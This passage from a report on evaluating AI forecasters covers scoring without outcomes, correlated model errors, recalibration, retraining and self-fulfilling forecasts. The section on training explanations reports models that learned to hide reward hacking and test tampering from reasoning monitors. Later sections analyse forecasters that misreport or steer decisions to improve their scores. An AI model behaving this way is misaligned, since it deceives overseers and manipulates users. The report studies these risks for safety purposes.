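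These methods are designed to stop people or models from lying or withholding effort. An AI forecaster's error about 2040 is more likely to be an honest mistake, and if the other models make the same mistake, its answer will predict theirs very well. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee of honesty also requires either that all the models start from the same beliefs or that the pool is large and varied. A handful of commercial forecasters is a small pool, and probably not a very varied one.

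### Stand-ins for the outcome

Surrogate scoring replaces the outcome with a stand-in that is available sooner but sometimes wrong, and then corrects for its errors. Let e0 be the chance that the stand-in shows "yes" when the event doesn't happen, and e1 the chance that it shows "no" when the event does. If S(p, s) is the ordinary score of a forecast p when the outcome is s, Liu and Chen's corrected score for a stand-in showing s (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

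[(1 − e(1−s)) S(p, s) − e(s) S(p, 1−s)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Take a forecast of 70% and a stand-in that is wrong 20% of the time either way. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The corrected scores are

Stand-in shows yes: (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.043

Stand-in shows no: (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.623

If the event happens, the stand-in shows yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which is the true score. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.49, which is also the true score.

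The spray trial is a stand-in of this kind, since it gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not colds will halve. The funder could therefore give the 7% forecast a corrected score in 2030, which would be −0.28 if the trial failed and 1.15 if it succeeded. A single corrected score means little, because the correction works only on average over many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 7% and another gives 20% on a set of independent questions whose true probabilities are all 7%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling reliably which forecaster was better would take about 120 real outcomes or about 950 stand-ins.

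The funder also has to use the right error rates. If this trial points the wrong way 30% of the time but the funder corrects for 20%, a forecast of 21% gets the best expected score, even though the true probability is 7%. Replication Markets, a project that collected forecasts about scientific claims, tried surrogate scoring on questions that might never resolve. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge, and says little can be claimed about whether the project identified the best experts.

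Liu and Chen estimate the error rates without knowing any outcomes. They collect three reports on each of many questions and count how often a given report is yes, how often a given pair are both yes, and how often all three are. These frequencies determine the error rates, provided that the reports' errors are independent and someone knows whether more or fewer than half of the events happen. But suppose three AI systems all copy their answers from the same news article. Whenever one answers yes, all three do, so the three frequencies are equal, and the equations imply that the systems never make mistakes.

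*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler alternative called proxy scoring, which moves the average forecast further from 50% and uses the result in place of the unknown outcome. Averaging AI forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share either.

### How much agreement is worth

FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% are close, but their agreement makes the forecasts more convincing only if neither forecaster relied on the other or on the same sources. AI forecasters learn from much the same text, often run on the same few base models, and read the same news.

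Plenty of evidence shows that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models used as judges and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among frontier models, even those from different companies.

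The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That correlation doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise", because the errors are measured against outcomes, and luck in an outcome affects all three. If two people forecast fair coin tosses and each independently strays from 50% by about ten percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.96.

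A rough correction is possible. If C is the covariance of two forecasters' errors, V₁ and V₂ are the variances, and N is the average variance that comes from luck in the outcomes, the correlation of their actual mistakes is

(C − N) / √((V₁ − N)(V₂ − N))

Nobody knows N, but it shouldn't be much larger than the best forecaster's Brier score on the same questions, since even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the error due to luck. Spiro's published figures imply an average variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125, and the Metaculus community scored 0.084. If N is 0.084, the correlation is 0.041 / 0.079, or about 0.5. If N is zero, meaning luck played no part, the correlation is about 0.77. The true value for these models is probably between the two. The models are old, had no search tools and seem to have remembered some of the outcomes, so the range could be different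 for current commercial systems.

If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second cold forecast would add much less. Suppose each system typically misses the true probability by five points. Averaging the two forecasts would reduce the typical error to 3.5 points if their errors were independent, but only to 4.3 with a correlation of 0.5. The correlated systems would also land within 1.8 points of each other 28% of the time, compared with 20% for independent ones. If their errors follow a bell curve, the gap between their forecasts doesn't indicate how far their average is from the truth, so two systems that have both misjudged the biology are just as likely to agree as two that have it right.

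Agreement can also be a sign that the question is easy. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, looked at 928 price forecasts from seven AI advisers, all built on Gemini, on the investment platform where he works. The average error was 10.3 percentage points when the advisers agreed most and 21.1 when they agreed least. Predicting no change in price gave similar errors on the same assets, 9.9 and 21.2, because the advisers agreed about assets whose prices didn't move much. For the cold question, a rule of giving every very ambitious health goal a 5% chance would come within four points of both systems' forecasts without any research.

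The problem is older than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that combining the COVID-19 forecasting models of 2020 to 2022 improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

Agreement between different models does work well in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement was the best way to choose among twelve candidate answers on every reasoning benchmark tested, though errors the models shared limited how well it worked. A hard maths problem can have thousands of wrong answers, so two models are unlikely to give the same one by chance. Forecasts of an unlikely event, however, are all near zero, so near-matches are common.

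An organisation can estimate the dependence between two systems by giving both a few hundred short-term questions on the same day, waiting for the outcomes, and applying the correction above. The market price's Brier score can serve as the limit on N. The organisation should block prediction-market websites during the test, because two systems that copy the same price will look more alike than they would if they had no price to copy.

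Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publicly lists forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch on the same events, with expert forecasts for six of them. As the events resolve, anyone can compare the systems' errors. But the forecasts were made up to six weeks apart, so news in between will make the systems look more independent than they are.

When choosing a second system, independence from the first may matter more than accuracy. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a formula to combine 15 models' forecasts. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), but not to more accurate models (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could still be due to chance.

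### Choosing a method

For the cold forecast, early indicators are the best option, because trials, approvals and sales figures will all arrive well before 2040. Each indicator needs three forecasts, one for the event, one for colds if it happens and one for colds if it doesn't. Twenty indicators would cost $480 at $8 a forecast. Somebody other than the vendor should choose them, since a vendor could pick events that are easy to predict and have little to do with colds.

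Indicators help less with questions that never resolve, such as how much difference a tenfold budget would make. Reciprocal scoring suits these questions better, using a panel of people who have good forecasting records and haven't seen the system's answer. A large gap between the panel's answer and the system's is a reason to look for information that only one of them had, and shouldn't automatically count against the system.

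Surrogate scoring makes sense for someone with hundreds of similar questions and past data to measure the stand-in's error rates. A drug company might have both, if it has early trial results for many past drugs and knows which eventually won approval. A funder with one question about colds has neither. Peer prediction is most useful when the concern is that a model is withholding information, and it needs several models that are unlikely to be withholding the same information.

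## Correcting the system without spoiling its explanations

An organisation that finds a fault in its forecaster can adjust the final number, repair the steps around the model, retrain the model on outcomes, or train it to explain itself better. Deeper corrections can improve the forecasts more, but they are also more likely to make the explanations less informative, so it makes sense to try the shallower ones first.

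### Recalibration

The usual method of recalibration is Platt scaling. It fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and outcomes, then replaces each new forecast p with p′, where

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

A slope b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The constant a shifts them all towards "yes" or towards "no". With a = 0 and b = 1.3, a forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, which become 2.33^1.3 = 3.01, or 75%. The AIA Forecaster's formula uses a = 0 and b = √3.

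When Metaculus fitted this adjustment to bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly contests, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. A forecaster would lose 0.016 by being about 13 points away from the true probability on every question, so this is a large gain for a step that takes very little work. Platt scaling also moved the Center for AI Safety's 2024 bot from behind the human crowd to ahead of it. The bot scored 0.0999 before scaling and 0.0934 after, while the crowd's unadjusted forecasts scored 0.0952.

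The fit needs a fair amount of data. If about two thirds of the forecasts lie between 18% and 82%, a slope of 1.3 fitted on 100 resolved questions has a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. That range includes slopes below 1, so the right correction might be in the opposite direction. With 400 questions, the range is about 1.0 to 1.6.

Recalibration can't improve discrimination, because any formula with a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order. It also applies the same formula to every question. Suppose a system is too cautious on questions that resolve within a year and needs a slope of 1.3 there, but is too confident on longer-term ones and needs 0.8. Nearly all its resolved questions will be short-term, so the fitted slope will be close to 1.3. That would change the 7% cold forecast to 3.3%, when the correct slope of 0.8 would have changed it to 11%.

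The adjustment moves the published number away from the one the rationale supports, so the vendor should publish both numbers, with the formula and the number of questions behind it. "The research gave 7%, and we publish 3.3% because this system's past forecasts were too close to 50%" is a faithful account of that step. A user who thinks the system's record doesn't cover colds in 2040 can then use the 7% instead.

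### Reviewing misses

One in ten events forecast at 90% should fail to happen, so a miss isn't necessarily a mistake. Here is an invented record of 1,000 such forecasts, in which 50 had a serious fault, such as a misread question, that made them no better than a coin toss:

| | Event happened | Event didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts | 874 | 76 |
| Faulty forecasts | 25 | 25 |

The system is almost perfectly calibrated, since 899 of the 1,000 events happened, but one forecast in twenty is worthless. Half of these worthless forecasts are among the successes, so someone who reviews only the misses will never see them. About three quarters of the misses are bad luck.

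To tell a fault from bad luck, a reviewer should look for something that would be wrong whatever the outcome. This is easiest when the reviewer doesn't know the outcomes, sees only documents that were available at the time, and reviews an equal number of successful and failed forecasts mixed together. The reviewer can then correct the suspected fault and rerun the forecast. If the forecast drops from 90% to 55%, for example, the fault had a large effect on it.

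People who run forecasting bots on Metaculus report faults of this kind. Bots confuse units, rely on stale news, or treat an open question as settled and give a near-certain answer. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built one of the best open-source bots, found that a single units bug had lost it 80 points on one question. By comparison, the best bots' extra tools added only 5 to 11 points per question over a plain version.

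A developer can fix most of these faults outside the model by converting units in code, showing the model the date of every article, and checking that the question is still open. These fixes don't train the model to change its explanations. Some bot makers also keep forecasts within limits, such as 3% and 97%. This reduces the damage from a misread question, but it doesn't correct the misreading, and it overstates the chance of very rare events.

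Reading only the misses can also suggest causes that aren't there. If 60% of the misses relied on a single news article, a reviewer might see that as a fault without knowing that 60% of the hits did too. A long list of failed 90% forecasts makes any system look overconfident. If the team in the example responded by lowering every 90% forecast to 80%, the average Brier score would get about 0.01 worse.

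### Retraining on outcomes

Some errors come from the model's own judgement, and correcting those means changing the model, usually by reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with reasoning and a forecast, and a program scores each forecast against the outcome. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the text of the better-scoring answers more likely and the text of the others less likely.

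Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The reward was the negative Brier score, so lower Brier scores are better. On 1,265 later questions, the model's score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price. The 0.190 comes from averaging forecasts over seven runs, which usually improves the score by itself. Another version trained on the same questions scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 could be due to chance.

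Small details of training can ruin calibration. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. But a popular training method divides the rewards on each question by their standard deviation, which makes the two gaps equally large. Because the 100% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, the model then learns to forecast 100%. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts made with this method were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. Without the division, only 7.9% were, although some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish.

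Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, retrained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Answering 50% every time scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. But the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model may have learned about events that happened after the test questions were asked. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on dates after their last training question had resolved. *FutureWorld* (2026) goes further by training on about 2,000 new questions a day and filling in each reward when the event resolves.

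Questions that ask for a name or a place need a reward for the answer as well as for the confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q².

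The expected score is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating that chance accurately. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would break this incentive. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an obviously wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

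On questions that require combining facts from several documents, training on correctness alone left a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward cut the error to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). But a separate classifier, fitted afterwards to estimate when the first model was right, did almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.21. The Brier term had a clearer advantage on six other sets of questions, 0.21 against 0.27. For an organisation whose questions don't change much, fitting a classifier afterwards may capture most of the gain without retraining the forecaster. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also reports that the largest and most reliable gains from training a small forecaster were in calibration and in how often it gave a usable answer.

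The p² formula gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, barely more than no answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a right answer raised the maximum average reward to p + p², or 0.11 for the same question, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters and had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which had not been trained this way.

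Almost all of these rewards depend only on the answer and its probability. If a model gives 90% for a bad reason and the event happens, training reinforces the bad reason along with the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) suggests this could teach models to write reasoning that fits the known result instead of the evidence available at the time. Sarfati and colleagues tested forecasters trained on outcomes and found that their reasoning often didn't show what had moved the forecast. The training may not be the cause, since general-purpose models have similar faults.

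Training on market prices instead of outcomes gives a less noisy target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes small models that beat the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 after training on the prices of 512 heavily traded questions. But rewarding a model for matching the market doesn't train it to find where the market is wrong. Metaculus tried a similar shortcut, tuning a bot's instructions to match the forecasts of its human community. In a live contest, the tuned bot did worse than the original, earning 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71.

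### Supervising the reasoning

The outcome of the cold question won't be available for training a model until 2040. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues for building systems out of steps that people can understand and check, and for rewarding good steps instead of good results. This would allow training on questions with no known answer, including long-range forecasts. It would also give a system less opportunity to earn rewards in ways its designers never intended.

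The main objection to having people judge each step of the system's reasoning is that it may make its forecasts less accurate, because people may reject steps that work and approve ones that don't. In mathematics this hasn't been much of a problem. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a checker trained on people's judgements of each step picked a correct solution to 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a checker trained only on final answers.

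People can recognise a wrong step in a proof, but their ratings of rationales from the IARPA tournament barely tracked accuracy. Metaculus's experiments with bots' instructions, though small, suggest a similar problem. Instructions described as "Bayesian", which sounds like what a reviewer would want, did worse than others in both rounds. But among the prizewinners in one contest, those who had their bots calculate base rates rigorously tended to score higher. So supervising a forecaster's steps could help or hurt, depending on whether the supervisors know which steps work, and the evidence so far doesn't settle how much it would reduce accuracy.

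A compromise is to make some of the stated reasons part of the calculation. In Mantic's system, the model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each. A program then calculates the probability from those figures. For the cold question, the model might give a 10% weight to a scenario with a breakthrough product, in which colds have a 52% chance of halving by 2040, and a 90% weight to one without it, in which they have a 2% chance. The forecast is then 0.1 × 52% + 0.9 × 2% = 7%. A funder who thinks the breakthrough scenario should have a 20% weight can see that the forecast would be 12%.

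These weights are faithful in a narrow but useful sense, because changing them changes the forecast. The model's reasons for choosing 10% could still be post hoc. The structure doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy. Mantic's model gained 7 points from training when it had the company's research and these tools, and 3 points when it had neither, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the research.

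### Training the explanation

There is good evidence that rewarding a model for writing better rationales can backfire, even if its current ones leave out what determined the forecast. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

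*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which could easily have been mistaken for an improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

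If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat on programming tasks in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

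This pressure can be unintentional. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports the same kind of unfaithful reasoning after training with a common penalty that keeps a model's text close to what it wrote before training. The models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem. Turtel and colleagues used this type of penalty for their forecaster, and their reward could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation in the reasoning trace. Both features put pressure on what the model writes, though neither was meant to hide anything.

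A forecaster may have less to hide than a model that cheats on programming tasks, but the same incentive exists. Suppose reviewers mark down rationales that lean on prediction markets, because they are paying for original analysis. The model can earn better marks by doing original analysis, which is hard, or by copying the market price and no longer mentioning it. In the Financial Times test of Federal Reserve forecasts, the rationales were useful because they stated that the forecasts relied on market prices. Training on reviewers' marks could remove that statement without reducing the reliance. A vendor that trains on customers' thumbs-up ratings would create the same incentive, probably without thinking of it as training the explanations.

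The simplest precaution is never to reward or penalise the forecaster for what it writes in its reasoning trace. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write there. If customers want clearer or shorter rationales, the vendor can train a separate model to write them from the traces, as long as that model's rewards are never used to train the forecaster. The separate model may learn to leave out unwelcome reasons, so the vendor should keep the original traces for audits.

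A more ambitious alternative is to reward explanations for helping an observer predict the system's other answers. Suppose an observer guesses the system's answers to related questions about colds. The guesses are off by an average of 6 percentage points without an explanation, 4.5 with another model's explanation of the same forecast, and 4 with the system's own. The reward should be based only on the half-point difference between the two explanations. Any sensible account of colds would provide the other 1.5 points of improvement, so rewarding that part would only teach the system to write well about colds.

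This reward has loopholes too. An explanation could list the answers to the most obvious related questions, so the trainer should choose the questions after the model has written the explanation. The system could also make its forecasts simpler and less accurate so that they are easier to predict. Keeping the forecaster fixed and training only the model that writes the explanations would prevent that. The half-point signal is also small compared with the usual variation between runs, so the training would need a great many questions. The idea is promising for research, but a buyer shouldn't pay extra for it without seeing results from tests that the training didn't use.

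### Testing again after each change

A vendor that replaces the underlying model will probably keep advertising the old accuracy figures. Those figures describe the old version, but a buyer doesn't always have to evaluate the new one from scratch. Before any outcomes are known, the buyer can run both versions on the same 200 questions, with the same saved sources, and measure how much the forecasts differ. At $8 a run, this costs $3,200.

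Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 5.2 percentage points. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, noise explains part of that, and the real difference is √(5.2² − 2 × 3²), or about 3 points. If each version typically misses the true probability by 10 points, their expected Brier scores can't differ by more than

0.03 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.006.

So for the kinds of question in the sample, the old record still applies to within 0.006. If the real difference were 10 points, the limit would be 0.02, and the old record would be of little use for comparing the system with good human forecasters.

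The tests that a change requires depend on how deep it goes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New recalibration formula | Calibration on questions not used in the fit, and coherence of the final forecasts |
| Repair of a fault | Past cases of that fault, and a random sample of forecasts that had no fault |
| New model, instructions or search tool | Accuracy in each class of question, the recalibration slope, coherence, and the tests of the explanations |
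| Retraining on outcomes | All of the above, using only events after the last training question resolved |
| Any reward that touches the reasoning or the rationale | All of the above, with at least one test of faithfulness that the training didn't use |

The recalibration slope is easy to forget when the model changes. If the new model is already well calibrated, the AIA Forecaster's formula would turn a correct 70% into 81%, which would worsen the Brier score by about 0.013 on average for such questions. That loss is equal to most of the improvement Metaculus got from recalibration.

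Coherence needs to be tested again after training, because training can improve results on most checks and worsen them on one. *OpenForecaster* reports that training cut the model's guaranteed losses on six of seven kinds of check but raised them by 46% on negation. An organisation that looked only at the total, which improved by 15%, would have missed the increase on negation.

About 200 resolved questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in average score between two versions of the same system, if the differences between their scores on each question have a standard deviation of 0.05. Until that many have resolved, the organisation should keep running the old version alongside the new one if the vendor allows it. It should also make one change at a time, and never judge a correction on the questions that prompted it.

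## Handling forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the funder reads the forecast, which gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and drops the project. Colds are then less likely to halve, so in 2040 the forecast will probably look good, partly because the funder believed it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions make it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. Researchers call both kinds performative.

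*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes a default more likely. Route-planning apps often have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid the roads where the app predicts a jam (*Performative Learning Theory*, 2026).

Honesty gives the best expected Brier score only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption is reasonable for a forecast that nobody reads, but less so for one that many people trust.

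### A bank run

Suppose that publishing a probability p of a run on a bank makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p, because worried depositors withdraw their money. The only forecast that is still true once published is the one where p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which is 50%. The expected Brier score for publishing p works out as

0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
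|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only true forecast in the table gets the worst score. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are both false but share the best score, even though the first nearly prevents the run and the second nearly guarantees it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which means predicting the world better, from steering, which means making the world easier to predict. A good Brier score can come from either.

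Weaker influence causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 12.5%, with an expected score of 0.109, but a forecast of zero gets a better score of 0.100.

Warnings have the opposite problem. Suppose a bank run is 90% likely, but a regulator will step in if the forecast is above 50%, cutting the risk to 5%. Then no published forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 90% probably saves the bank but has an expected Brier score of 0.77, where lower is better. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 50%, at 0.25, but it leaves the run 90% likely because the regulator does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask about future risks, they want warnings that stop themselves from coming true.

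Good accuracy can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the slow group survive six months with or without treatment, while the fast group's survival falls from 50% to 30% when the hospital stops treating them. These extra deaths double the gap between the groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

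### Remedies and what they cost

The usual response to changing outcomes is to retrain the system on them. In the bank example, if the system published 10%, runs would happen 18% of the time. After retraining it would publish 18%, runs would happen 24.4% of the time, and after 17 rounds the forecast would be within a point of 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable forecast like this if the measure of error is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Until then the user gets false forecasts, and each round needs enough banks to measure how often runs happen. The stable forecast may not be worth reaching, since the risk of a run rises from 18% to 50% as the forecasts become true. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on the forecast with the worst expected score, as it does here.

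Another option is to change the scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a false forecast, and that this is typical under fairly mild assumptions. In the paper's simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. The paper also proves that, for yes/no questions, a special rule can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

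This makes the penalties very lopsided. For the bank run, an exponential rule of this kind could make 55% the best-scoring forecast, and the true probability would then be 54%, an error of only one point. But the rule would penalize the same small error about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as heavily at 75% as at 25%, so a system trained this way would have almost no incentive to be accurate at the low end. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

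*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring only forecasts that nobody sees. Its counterfactual oracle answers every question, but a random mechanism occasionally hides the answer, and the system earns a reward only in those cases. Influencing readers therefore cannot increase its reward. The system learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may not be what the user needs. For example, if a bank run has a 10% chance of happening when no forecast is published, the system forecasts 10%, even if publishing that figure raises the risk to 18%.

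An experiment illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction raised profits. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The method is also expensive. If the operator hides 5% of forecasts, getting 1,000 hidden ones to score takes 20,000 questions, or $160,000 at $8 each. Users get no answer to one question in twenty. They can't ask a second system instead, because the first might anticipate that and base its forecast on people reading the second system's answer.

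*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a less demanding version: ask the system for the probability on the assumption that its answer has no influence, and have a second copy judge whether revealing the answer could do harm. This depends on the system following the assumption. Users shouldn't take that for granted, because telling models to ignore what they knew about past events worked only partly.

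Forecasts for each possible response avoid some of these problems, but they create a new incentive to misreport. Suppose colds have a 9% chance of halving with the funder's money and a 2% chance without it, and the funder will pay if the first forecast is at least 5%. If the system reports 9%, the funder pays and the system's expected Brier score is 0.082 (lower is better). If it reports 3% instead, the funder refuses, so the project never happens and the 3% forecast is never scored. The system is then judged only on its 2% forecast, with an expected score of 0.020.

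*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by making two or more forecasters compete. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Talking the funder out of the project makes the question easier for both, so neither gains. If one forecasts 3% and the other 9%, a funder who acts on the more hopeful forecast pays for the project, and the forecaster that gave 3% expects to lose by 0.0036. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are stable under this kind of scoring rule, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this.

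The user has to pay for at least two systems and list the possible responses in enough detail. If the only options are "fund" and "don't fund", a system can still influence how much the funder gives. The proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters don't, so a funder who always acts on the more optimistic forecast will often be acting on the more mistaken one. In the basic version, only the forecast for the chosen action has to be accurate. And because each system is scored relative to the other, two systems that make the same mistake will both score zero.

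*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its published forecasts. The proposal is still theoretical, and it sets requirements for preparing the training data without giving a complete method.

### Evidence from experiments

Most of these results are mathematical, and the experiments with trained systems are small. Hudson trained models on a problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this, and reduced it in models that had already learned to steer the user. This is evidence that competition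 can work as a remedy, but not that commercial forecasters steer their users.

Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't directly reward steering, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition between vendors might favour systems whose forecasts happen to influence events. For example, if customers choose the vendor with the best record, and that record is partly due to forecasts that moved markets, they unintentionally select for influence.

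The evidence is better that people react to predictions they believe come from an AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants. In the main task, people could take a closed box alone or take it along with a guaranteed dollar. They were told that an AI had put $3 in the closed box if it predicted they would leave the dollar, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the second study, the supposed AI hadn't predicted anything, but 42 to 45% of participants left the dollar, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box.

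In another study, participants played five rounds. The system always predicted the same choice for a given participant, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The gain came from people whose closed box was empty every time and who learned to take the dollar, as most people did without an AI, so calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Naito and Shirado do, seems too strong. But the result does show that a system's accuracy can rise without the system improving.

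An organisation can test by experiment whether its forecasts change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes. If a different prediction raises the frequency of an event from 10% to 15%, the paper's formula gives about 340 cases per group, which provides only a roughly 50% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance requires about 690 per group. Nobody should publish random forecasts of bank runs, but a company could show a random half of its project managers the forecast that their project will be late.

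### Prediction as power

Forecasts would still have some influence on events even if every forecast were honest. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, which uses a different formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. Whoever makes that choice exercises power over the bank's depositors. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit.

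In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz calls many predictions "power plays in disguise". In an interview, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she describes an algorithm that rates a job applicant as unemployable. If most employers use much the same algorithm, nobody hires the applicant, and the vendor can count this as a correct prediction. She also argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, it's because somebody is determining what those people do.

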